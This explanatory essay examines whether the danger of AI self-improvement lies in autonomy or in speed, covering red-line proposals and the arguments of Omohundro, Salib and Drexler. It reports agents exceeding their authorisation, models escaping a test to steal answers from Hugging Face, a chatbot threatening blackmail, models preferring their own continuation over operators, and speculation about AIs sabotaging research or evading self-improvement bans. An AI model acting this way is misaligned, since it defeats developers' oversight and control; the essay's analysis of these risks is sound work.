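# Whether the danger of AI self-improvement lies in its autonomy or in its speed

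## What does a ban on unapproved AI self-improvement actually forbid?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, but it was mostly speculation until the 2020s, when AI companies began using their own models for parts of their research. Since 2024, groups of scientists and public figures have proposed red lines for AI, meaning limits that governments would agree no AI system or developer may cross. One of these, as usually worded, forbids an AI system from improving itself without explicit human approval.

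Whether a ban should target unapproved self-improvement depends on what makes self-improvement dangerous. On the autonomy view, the main danger is that AI can improve itself without human direction. On the speed view, the main danger is that its capabilities may grow faster than people can understand, test or govern them, even if they approved the improvement.

### How developers build a frontier model

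A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. In pre-training, an algorithm running on thousands of specialised chips adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting a very large body of text and other data. In post-training, the developers turn the network into a useful assistant or agent (a model that uses software tools and works through many steps towards a goal). Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. The developers then test the model and release it if they are satisfied with the results.

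This outline leaves out most of the work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) finds the division into pre-training and post-training too crude for tracking automation, and instead lists more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much of this work as trying to get a new improvement into one of the company's core models. Researchers devise a change, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the ideas that succeed. A problem at any one of these steps can delay the rest.

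AI already does a good deal of this. In May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Engineers there can give Claude a goal without a method, and it matches or beats skilled people at carrying out experiments that someone else has specified. It is much weaker at choosing what to pursue. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents produced. People at the company still set priorities, judged which results to follow up and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

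### The loose and the strict sense of self-improvement

This is recursive self-improvement in the loose sense. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping to develop more capable AI, which can contribute to further advances. Under this definition, human researchers may stay in charge throughout. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the company claimed the model had helped to engineer itself. That also fits the loose sense, since OpenAI's engineers were running the project and the model was speeding them up.

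Anthropic uses the term more strictly, for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". By that standard, nobody has achieved RSI yet. OpenAI uses the term both ways, calling what its agents do now "progress toward RSI" and the end point "full RSI". *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some observers object to the looser usage because agents that answer engineers' requests are a long way from agents that manage the whole endeavour.

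There is a range between the two senses. Epoch AI rates each research task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. So a task can be very highly automated on this scale and still have a person approve the output.

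The word "self" is also ambiguous. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found the vocabulary of self-improvement applied to a chatbot that revises its own draft, a model that trains on data it generated, an agent that rewrites its own code, and a system that conducts AI research. The survey also sorted the work into three groups by who checks the improvement: a person reviews every change, a person audits the outcomes of an automatic check, or no person is involved and the loop is closed. Nearly all the papers belong to the second group, though the survey could not count work that companies keep private. At the frontier companies, the important improvement mostly happens when a model helps to make its successor, and each such round is called a generation.

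The strict sense is the older one. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes a 1965 article in which the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

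Good's argument combines two ideas, that the machine takes over the designing and that its abilities go far beyond ours. Later writers mostly kept them together. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, explains why. An agent that adds the same amount of ability at every step improves linearly. If it also gets better at making improvements, the steps grow and its ability increases exponentially. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accordingly expected a "hard takeoff", a fast and abrupt rise in capability in one place. But the strict definition sets no rate. An AI system that designed its successor entirely alone would still satisfy Anthropic's wording if a shortage of chips made the work take ten years.

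### The two red-line texts

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes red lines for uses from red lines for behaviours. A red line for uses prohibits people from using AI for certain purposes, such as social scoring. Under a red line for behaviours, the system must be designed never to act in the forbidden way, even if a user explicitly tells it to.

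The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, held its second session in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the scientists presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials on the second day. IDAIS published those conclusions as the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The first of its five red lines rules out any AI system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". A second sentence extends the ban beyond exact copies to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Without that sentence, the ban would not cover the usual case, in which the improved system is a new model and the old one is unchanged.

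The series' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists twenty-five signatories. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, also signed, along with the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance. The Beijing list shows no one with a post at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

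This line contains an approval qualifier, words that lift the ban once a person has agreed. The other four lines concern undue power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, and deception of designers or regulators. None of them contains an express exception for human approval, though the cyberattack line also covers only what a system does autonomously. Such an exception is hard to square with the idea of a behaviour that a system must refuse even under instruction. The organisers' own summary omits approval and describes a ban on systems that can "autonomously" replicate or improve, which suggests that they treated "unapproved" and "autonomous" as the same thing.

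At their next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists adopted IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which would require frontier developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. A much larger campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, took up the idea a year later. The Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it at a United Nations meeting in New York on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley organised the campaign. According to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations had signed at the launch. The individuals included ten Nobel laureates and staff of OpenAI,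 Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The number of individual signatories later passed 300.

Signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. The statement they signed does not mention self-improvement. The wording comes from an example in the answers to common questions on the campaign's website, labelled "autonomous self-replication". This example would prohibit developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", and the campaign credits it to Chinese and American scientists. The campaign also says that it endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. So by signing, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an agreement but did not accept this example as part of it.

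Compared with the Beijing text, the campaign's example drops the requirement of human assistance and adds the word "significantly". That word refers to the size of an improvement, and neither text mentions its speed. The OECD-hosted essay shortens the wording further, to copying or improving "without human approval", and says this ban is easier to define than one on power-seeking because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. That is plausible for copying but less so for improving, given how many different things Chen and colleagues found being called self-improvement.

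### Who directs the improvement, and how fast it goes

Autonomy is the degree to which AI systems choose, carry out and accept improvements without human direction, and it can vary widely, whereas approval is a single act. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, people picked an open problem in AI safety and wrote the rubric for scoring answers, and Claude-powered agents then proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. A person had approved the project, but people set its direction only at the outset.

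Speed is the gain in capability per unit of calendar time, measured against a stated past rate. If a year brings as much progress as five years at the past rate, the speed is 5. How much progress that represents depends heavily on the past rate chosen. One common measure of capability is the length of the tasks that AI can complete reliably, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic reports that this length used to double about every seven months and has more recently doubled about every four. At the older pace, five years of progress is between eight and nine doublings, or growth of roughly 380 times. At the newer pace, it is fifteen doublings, or about 33,000 times. Measured against the older trend, the recent one already has a speed of 1.75. Other measures of capability would also need a baseline.

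Four invented cases pull the two questions apart. All of them take the older, slower trend as the past rate.

1. An agent working on a company's training software alters its own training without permission. The change makes the next version slightly better, by about as much as a week of ordinary progress. Nobody approved it, and the overall pace hardly moves.
2. A company's leadership approves a programme in which automated researchers, AI systems able to do the work of human AI researchers, propose, run and interpret the experiments. The programme delivers five years of progress in one. Everything happens with permission.
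3. Agents start training successors that nobody approved, and each successor goes on to train the next. This also yields five years of progress in one.
4. Engineers use coding assistants every day and review what the assistants write. They choose the experiments and decide what goes into the next model. Progress keeps its past rate.

Case 2 extrapolates from declared plans, though the factor of five is only illustrative. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Anthropic thinks the world is probably heading toward AI doing most of the work of AI development while people still set directions and judge results. Agents can also reach the equipment in cases 1 and 3. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

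On a plain reading, the Beijing line forbids cases 1 and 3 and permits cases 2 and 4. A rule aimed only at speed would forbid cases 2 and 3 and permit cases 1 and 4. Case 1 might also be lawful under the campaign's example, because a week's worth of progress is hardly a significant improvement. The autonomy view and the speed view both rule out case 3 and allow case 4. They differ on case 1, a small change that no one approved, and case 2, a very large change that someone approved.

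## Why might the danger lie in improvement that humans do not direct?

The unapproved change in case 1 improved the system only as much as a week of ordinary progress would. On the autonomy view it is still alarming, because nobody had a chance to refuse it and nothing stops the agent from making another. The arguments for this view are that a person can do things an automatic process cannot, and that AI systems are likely to go wrong if people leave them to improve themselves.

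### Open and closed loops

Engineers distinguish between open-loop and closed-loop systems. An open-loop system carries out its plan whatever the results, like a toaster that runs for two minutes even if the bread is burning. A closed-loop system measures its results and adjusts to them, as a thermostat does. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, applies the distinction to AI. An open-loop paperclip machine cannot improve itself. Someone has to improve it, and that person can first consider whether they should. A closed-loop machine can improve without anyone considering this. The post draws the same contrast between a nuclear response system in which a person must decide to launch and a "dead hand" that launches automatically.

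People can still say no at several points in frontier AI development, such as when they decide what goes into the next model or whether to release it. Anthropic calls an undated future stage, when agents build and train models themselves, "closing the loop". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the company's forecast that each version of Claude could then come from the previous one "without human involvement". Even a reviewer who approves nearly everything can reject the one change that looks wrong. Without a reviewer, the process continues until it runs out of chips or someone outside intervenes.

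In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says fully autonomous self-improvement is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity." But he says the really important feature is that AI works much faster than people, so research accelerates as AI does more of it. His reasoning supports the view that the danger lies in speed at least as much as the view that it lies in autonomy.

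The post on closed loops proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially those that improve themselves or train other AIs. Its author guesses that this would make us perhaps 20% safer, despite several problems. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together. A chatbot whose weights never change can still adjust its behaviour using its memory of earlier conversations. A closed-loop system could also pass for an open-loop one until it was too late to control it. Finally, people will keep improving open-loop systems, which may make those systems dangerous. This last problem is essentially case 2, the approved programme that delivers five years of progress in one year.

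Not every closed loop is dangerous. A commenter on the post notes that factories have used neural networks for closed-loop control since the mid-1990s. Engineers there limit how far and how fast the system may change each setting. An AI system in charge of training its successor would have far more freedom, and supporters of the autonomy view worry about that freedom combined with the lack of supervision.

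### Faults that pass from one model to the next

Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended, and it already happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user, but says it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow a loss of control. Anthropic warns that if models build their successors, today's rare misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

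A hypothetical example shows how this could escape notice. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000, and each generation multiplies that rate by 1.5. After ten generations, the model misbehaves in nearly 6% of tasks. But the first generation raises the rate only from 0.1% to 0.15%, and by the usual statistical standards, telling those rates apart reliably would take nearly 80,000 test tasks per model. The change is easier to detect if each version is compared with the original model, as in *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for monitoring self-improvement that measures this drift. The tenth generation misbehaves only 1.5 times as often as the ninth, but 58 times as often as the original.

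*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, October 2026) showed that a model's safety can decay through training on its own safe answers. In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra text, such as feedback, and the student, which does not see that text, learns to answer as the teacher does. The updated model then becomes the teacher for the next round. The experiments used twenty harmful requests, all of which the models initially handled safely, and a harmless extra remark such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls".

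They then tested the models on 440 unsafe questions that had not appeared in training. When the remark was "Excellent", compliance rose from 31% to 97% in one model and from 26% to 94% in another. It did not rise when the extra text was an instruction to refuse. In a more realistic version, where a simulated user praised the model for refusing, compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. Larger models deteriorated more. The models did as well as before on mathematics and on following instructions. The researchers suspect that the remark slightly shifts the probabilities of an answer's first few words, which largely determine whether the model refuses, and that each round amplifies the shift.

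The experiment has limits as evidence about self-improvement. The researchers tested two families of fairly small models and reported the versions with the highest scores for harmful behaviour, leaving out those that had begun to produce nonsense. Harmless requests chosen at random did not have the effect, and the researchers needed a special search to find ones that did. They were not trying to make the models more capable, so they do not know whether training for better coding, say, would erode safety in the same way. An existing safety test revealed the fault, which supports having someone check the model between rounds, though that person would have missed the fault without ordering the test.

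A model might also pass on its own traits deliberately. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on statements about what the word "I" means for a language model. Some versions learned that they were their weights or a single running process, and others that they were their model family, their goal or their preferences. The training text contained no wishes or intentions. Hao and Ho then gave the models a scenario in which the model had developed a more capable successor and was about to retire. The model could make the successor its own continuation, make it put the old model's instructions before the operator's, or make it follow the operator.

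Without the special training, the models chose their own continuation over the operator 4% of the time. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so 43% to 48% of the time. The models were answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations and had no real power over a successor. Still, telling a model what it is changed its answers about whom the next model should serve.

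*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a system that revises its own method of improvement may also relax its criteria for accepting a change. Any guarantee that held for the old method then needs checking again. A person outside the process can keep the criteria fixed, or at least notice when they change.

### Why an AI might improve itself unasked

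So far these faults have come from how people train models. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain drives, including a drive to improve themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in a 2014 book. According to a summary of the book by the think tank IEET, nearly any agent is likely to pursue things that are likely to help it achieve its final goals, whatever those goals are and in a wide range of circumstances. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. Greater intelligence seems to be one of those things, since it would help an agent that aims to cure a disease as well as one that aims to win at chess.

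*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI internally, applies the argument to systems that carry out long projects such as frontier AI research. It stresses that the argument does not depend on a system being malicious or even "wanting" power. The concern about an automated researcher hardly depends on the general argument. Because its assignment is already to build better AI, such a researcher could exceed its authority just by doing more of what its developers asked for.

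The argument is weaker for modest goals. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. Extreme power would help with many open-ended goals but is of little use for having fun tonight. Some philosophers go further and doubt that an agent with randomly selected desires would be more likely than not to enhance its own intelligence. *Misalignment or misuse?* replies that this objection mostly concerns single decisions, while the dangerous cases involve long sequences of them. It also accepts that settling the matter would ultimately take extensive empirical evidence.

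Omohundro did not think that prohibiting self-improvement would work. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), Omohundro imagines a system that feels nauseous at the thought of changing its own code. It might build other agents to do the forbidden work, or add a new layer on top of its code and change that instead. Omohundro called stopping such systems from improving themselves "a hopeless task" and recommended making sure that they behave well as they improve. This supports the autonomy view's account of the danger but not its usual remedy, a red line for behaviours, because the system itself has to keep to it.

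### Would an AI want a better successor?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the standard argument defeats itself (*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, 2024). He accepts the usual reasons for people to fear a very capable AI: it can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, most goals give it a reason to gain power, and nobody knows how to give it exactly the goals they want. But an AI has the same reasons to fear building a more capable successor. If the successor has different goals, it will compete with its maker for resources and probably win.

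An AI may not be able to avoid this by copying its own goal into the successor, for two reasons that Salib gives. First, the successor could become a rival. If training rewarded an AI only for paperclips it made itself, a successor with a copy of that reward will want to be the one making the paperclips. Second, training can give a system a goal that only resembles the intended one. In one experiment, an AI that earned rewards for opening chests learned to value collecting keys, and kept collecting them when it had far more keys than chests. Similarly, an AI that learned to make paperclips might really value bending metal, and could train a successor on the same reward and get one that values casting metal instead. To pass on what it really values, it would have to find those values among billions of weights, which human researchers cannot do either.

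Some readers objected that an AI could modify itself instead of building a successor. Salib, replying on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, said the problem is the same, because a modified system with different goals will want to keep them and will not change back. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly finds no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and making sure your own goals stay the same.

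Salib argues that whether a real AI would see the danger in time depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk, and to align a successor with its own goals.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself, then pauses once it sees the risk | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without a pause | High |
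| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AIs to understand the argument for AI risk first, then become able to improve AI, and only then learn to align it. Most people can follow the argument, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs could choose. If alignment is instead the easiest of the three, people would probably solve it soon too, which would be good news.

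Competition might still push reluctant AIs into improving themselves, as it does with companies. But Salib thinks AIs could cooperate better than people, for example by showing each other their code. They might even sabotage human research by corrupting data or planting bugs, so that nobody could build the systems they feared. This is not very reassuring, because AIs that behaved like this would prevent an intelligence explosion only by defying their developers.

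Salib conceded to a critic, Wei Dai, that some improvements carry little risk of changing a system's goals, and agreed that a modest increase in processor speed would probably be safe. But he maintained that the safer improvements were also less likely to transform what a system can do. That seems doubtful for AI research, where a system that ran ten times faster could do far more work without any change to its goals.

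AI systems may also lack the preferences that Salib's argument requires. Hao and Ho asked their models whether they would agree to be shut down and replaced. Versions trained to identify with their preferences accepted an identical replacement 84% of the time but an unrelated one only 13% of the time, much as Salib would predict. Models without this training accepted the unrelated replacement 58% of the time, more often than they accepted the identical one. So caution about successors may depend on how developers train a model, and the first AI to improve itself could lack that caution. Hao and Ho did not test Salib's claim directly, since none of their questions about successors let the model decline to build one.

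A system that expects its developers to replace it within months anyway might also choose to build the successor itself, which would at least give it some influence over the successor's goals. Salib acknowledges that people are likely to stop running obsolete models, but sees this as another reason for AIs to obstruct human research.

Salib posted the first version of the paper in May 2023, when AI systems were not yet very good at AI research. They now do a great deal of it, and progress has not levelled off. This does not refute the prediction, because people have been driving the progress. The paper explicitly excludes narrow, tool-like systems that people use to improve AI, though Salib regards them as a serious danger. Much of what Claude and OpenAI's agents do today is closer to this kind of tool use than to an AI deciding for its own purposes to become more capable.

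If Salib is right, a ban on AI improving itself on its own forbids something that the most capable systems would mostly avoid. The greater danger would come from people ordering an AI to build something more capable than itself, which the approval qualifier allows. Salib warns that people could waste the pause by pushing AI to superhuman levels themselves. If Salib is wrong, the ban addresses a real hazard, but Omohundro's warning applies. Governments could not rely on the AI to obey, and would need developers to control the AI's access to chips, training software and its own weights.

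### Agents that exceeded their permission

AI agents exceeded their authorisation in several incidents in 2026, including the one at OpenAI in July. These incidents confirm one premise of the autonomy view, that a system can take steps its operators never approved, even inside the company that built it. They also suggest that telling an agent what it may do is not enough to make it comply.

These cases are weaker evidence for the rest of the autonomy view, because none of the systems was improving itself and getting around a restriction is much easier than training a frontier model. Training also occupies thousands of chips, which gives people more time to notice. People at OpenAI did notice and stepped in, which is the kind of intervention that proponents of the autonomy view want to preserve, but they did so after the damage.

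### Someone to answer for the decision

Requiring approval also makes someone responsible. If a company must record who approved each step and on what evidence, investigators can later ask that person what they knew. People also tend to examine a decision more carefully when their name is on it. When an agent changes its own training without permission, the company may still be liable, but nobody there decided to make the change.

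Rivals may also find this rule easier to accept than a limit on progress. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. But it considers verification very hard, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. An approval rule requires less trust between competitors, because each company can keep its researchers, chips and schedule, and the ordinary research in case 4 stays legal. This may help explain why the head of a Chinese AI company signed the same text as Hinton and Bengio. Some of the signatories would probably not have signed a broader ban.

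All this assumes that the person who approves a step understands it. In the experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a manager who saw only the scores for mathematics and following instructions would have had no reason to object to a model that now complied with almost every harmful request. The person must also be free to refuse. Someone who would lose the project to a rival by refusing, or who has one hour to review a month of changes, may well approve a step without knowing whether it is safe.

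## Why might fast improvement be dangerous even when people approve it?

On the speed view, the programme in case 2, which makes five years of progress in one, could end badly even if the people who approve the AI company's research understand it and are free to refuse. It could also become that fast without any AI system acting on its own initiative.

### Drexler's route to an intelligence explosion

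In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that the most direct path to an intelligence explosion is to automate AI research and development, rather than to build one machine that redesigns itself, the scenario in most early writing on the subject. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. Developers can automate these tasks one at a time, without a system that can do everything, and each new tool speeds up the rest of the work. Drexler reasons that if AI can take over any given research task, it can eventually take over all of them, and then nothing obvious limits the pace of improvement.

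This process doesn't need an agent that rewrites itself. It might produce one, which could be dangerous, but combining every research skill in a single agent would make the work harder with no offsetting benefit. Drexler complained that many people had become complacent because they thought an intelligence explosion couldn't happen until such an agent existed.

Companies now automate research much as Drexler described, at the request of the people who run the research. He expected many specialised systems to do this work, but a general model such as Claude now both writes the code and runs the experiments. Still, improvement can become very fast even when people ask for every step. The Beijing red line covers such work, but a company that follows Drexler's route has approved it from the start.

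Drexler thought that fast improvement need not sacrifice safety. People who take part in the research may delay it, but others can set its goals and monitor it from outside without slowing it down. His argument relies partly on basic research having no direct effect on the outside world, and that assumption failed at OpenAI in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that two of the company's models broke out of an internal test and reached the open internet. They then breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

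### Anthropic's three futures

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's arm for research on the effects of AI, described three ways AI development might go. In the first, progress levels off, perhaps because chips or electricity run short, and the world gradually absorbs the AI it already has. In the second, which they think the world is probably heading into, AI does most of the development work under human direction and the gains compound. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the supply of computing power determines how fast AI improves.

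Favaro and Clark think the first future is unlikely and are "more worried about the next two", because these would move faster and leave far less time to prepare. Anthropic is therefore also worried about a future in which people remain in charge. In that future, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, a government could surveil its whole population, and a propagandist could tailor manipulation to each person. An obedient AI could be used for all of this. Full autonomy would add the danger of compounding misalignment.

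*Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, an essay by Fist and Khan from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, separates the two dangers more explicitly. Automated research could bring forward risks that would otherwise arrive much later, and it could reduce human oversight. Either could cause serious harm without the other. Fist and Khan admit that these risks are hard to evaluate with the existing evidence, but they cannot rule out large jumps in capability every week or even every day.

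### Safety research that takes calendar time

AI can speed up some safety research. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, agents outperformed two human researchers, although the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Other safety work takes months however many agents a company has. Auditors need practice, investigators have to work out why an incident happened, and some faults appear only after people have used a model for a while. Tests also need replacing as models become too capable for them. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

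The policy writer Samuel Hammond, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, points out that slow human work used to leave gaps between new models. Researchers used these unplanned gaps to probe what a model could do, design better tests and develop new ways of aligning it. Hammond wants companies to deliberately create such gaps once automation has removed them.

Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, puts the average time between new models at four months. If a company made improvements of the same size five times as fast, a new model would arrive about every 24 days. During a six-month safety study of one model, seven more would appear. The researchers would then have to check whether their findings still applied to the latest model, and another would probably appear before they finished.

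Requiring approval prevents this danger only if the person in charge refuses to continue until the necessary research is finished. Refusing would slow the programme down, which is what the speed view recommends. Someone who approves each step on the best evidence available that day has followed the rule, even though the research is still unfinished.

There is some evidence that time for safety research has become more valuable. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, on thezvi, quotes a commenter who used to think slowing down was pointless, since a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have changed nothing. The commenter now thinks six extra months might decide the outcome, because AI agents have made the best safety researchers they know so much faster. This is only one person's impression, but it does answer the common reply that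 AI will speed up safety work too, since faster safety work would make each month of delay more useful.

### Faults that surface late

A company can also approve a model in good faith and discover a problem with it months later. According to thezvi, OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face.

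A fault that stays hidden for four months affects one further generation if a company builds a new model every four months, and five if it works five times as fast. Each of these models may have written training code or produced data for the next one, or run the tests that people relied on when they approved it. To be sure of removing the fault, the company would have to go back to the last model without it. It would lose four months of work, which in case 2 equals twenty months of progress at the old rate. With competitors close behind, its managers would be tempted to patch the newest model instead.

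Approval does not prevent any of this, because the people who approved the models did not know about the fault. Approval records would at least help investigators work out which models it had affected.

### Laws and defences that lag

Most of the people who have to adapt to each new model do not work for AI companies. In its first weeks, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic says defenders now struggle more to patch flaws fast enough than to find them. Somebody has to write each patch, check that it breaks nothing and install it on every affected machine, and until that is done, attackers can exploit the flaw on any machine without the patch.

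The danger may be greater in biology. AI models can already design working viral genomes, and they outperform human virologists on questions about complex laboratory procedures. Fist and Khan fear that virus engineering is "offense-dominant", meaning that better AI helps attackers more than defenders. Good protective equipment has to exist in large quantities before an attack, and faster AI progress leaves less time to make it.

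Fast improvement could outpace governments. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect new weapons, questions about the rights of digital beings and disputes over resources in space to arrive much faster than institutions are designed to handle. They argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, even if AI did not improve its own software and computing power stopped growing. If they are right, a ban on self-improvement would remove only part of the problem, however it was worded. Self-improvement could still make progress much faster. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better software needs no new factories, so improvements to it could outrun society's ability to prepare.

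Preparation for governing self-improving AI has barely begun. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology announced $875,000 for research into how to do it (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI)*, 2026). The institute noted that there is no agreement on which signs of self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

An executive's approval does not protect a hospital that has not installed its patches. A government agency could protect it better if it had the power to withhold approval until defences were ready. But neither of the red-line texts requires the human who approves to represent anyone outside the company.

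### A lead that others cannot close

AI companies often use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. At the past rate of progress, this gives them a modest advantage over everyone else. At five times that rate, a model held back for three months is fifteen months of ordinary progress ahead of publicly available models. On the older trend, in which the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every seven months, a three-month lead means handling tasks about a third longer than anyone else's AI can, while a fifteen-month lead means handling tasks more than four times as long.

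Fist and Khan worry that one company could gain a large advantage in cyberattacks or persuasion, or huge economic power. They concede this is speculative for AI, but companies have abused great power before. The United Fruit Company successfully lobbied for a military coup in Guatemala, and drug makers who misled regulators contributed to the opioid crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the challenges the world should prepare for. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify concentration of power as a systemic risk, which can arise even if no AI system misbehaves.

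Approval protects least against the harm of an owner using AI to gain power. The executives who would approve the acceleration stand to gain from it, or at least work for the company that does. Solving alignment would not help either, since an AI that reliably does what its owners want is more useful to an owner who wants power.

Some people would rather make AI widely available than slow it down. In July 2026, Microsoft, NVIDIA and more than 200 other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the letter's warning that relying on a few closed models "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers". But publishing an old model does little to close the gap if its owner is already several generations ahead. Publishing it would also give attackers the same model as defenders,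 which matters a great deal if attacking with viruses really is easier than defending against them.

### Rivals who react in fear

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. All of them would be better off if everybody slowed down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. Faster progress makes the dilemma worse because a company that pauses falls further behind. When progress is slow, a company that spends three extra months on safety tests can hope to catch up. In case 2, those three months could put it behind by what used to be more than a year of progress.

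Governments have similar reasons to worry. Goldstein describes how, in June 2026, the US government cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. He also cites reports that Anthropic engineers were working with the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. A government that sees a rival country's AI company as part of that country's military might rush its own systems into use, steal the company's model or sabotage its data centres before seeing what a year of fivefold progress produces. This is a guess about how frightened governments would behave, but a short warning time would leave them little chance to find out whether their fears were justified.

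Approval inside one company would not reassure rival governments. A public record of it might even alarm them more, by confirming that the acceleration was deliberate. Requiring their joint approval would reassure them more, because each government could then refuse a step it feared.

### The *Pacing the Frontier* statement

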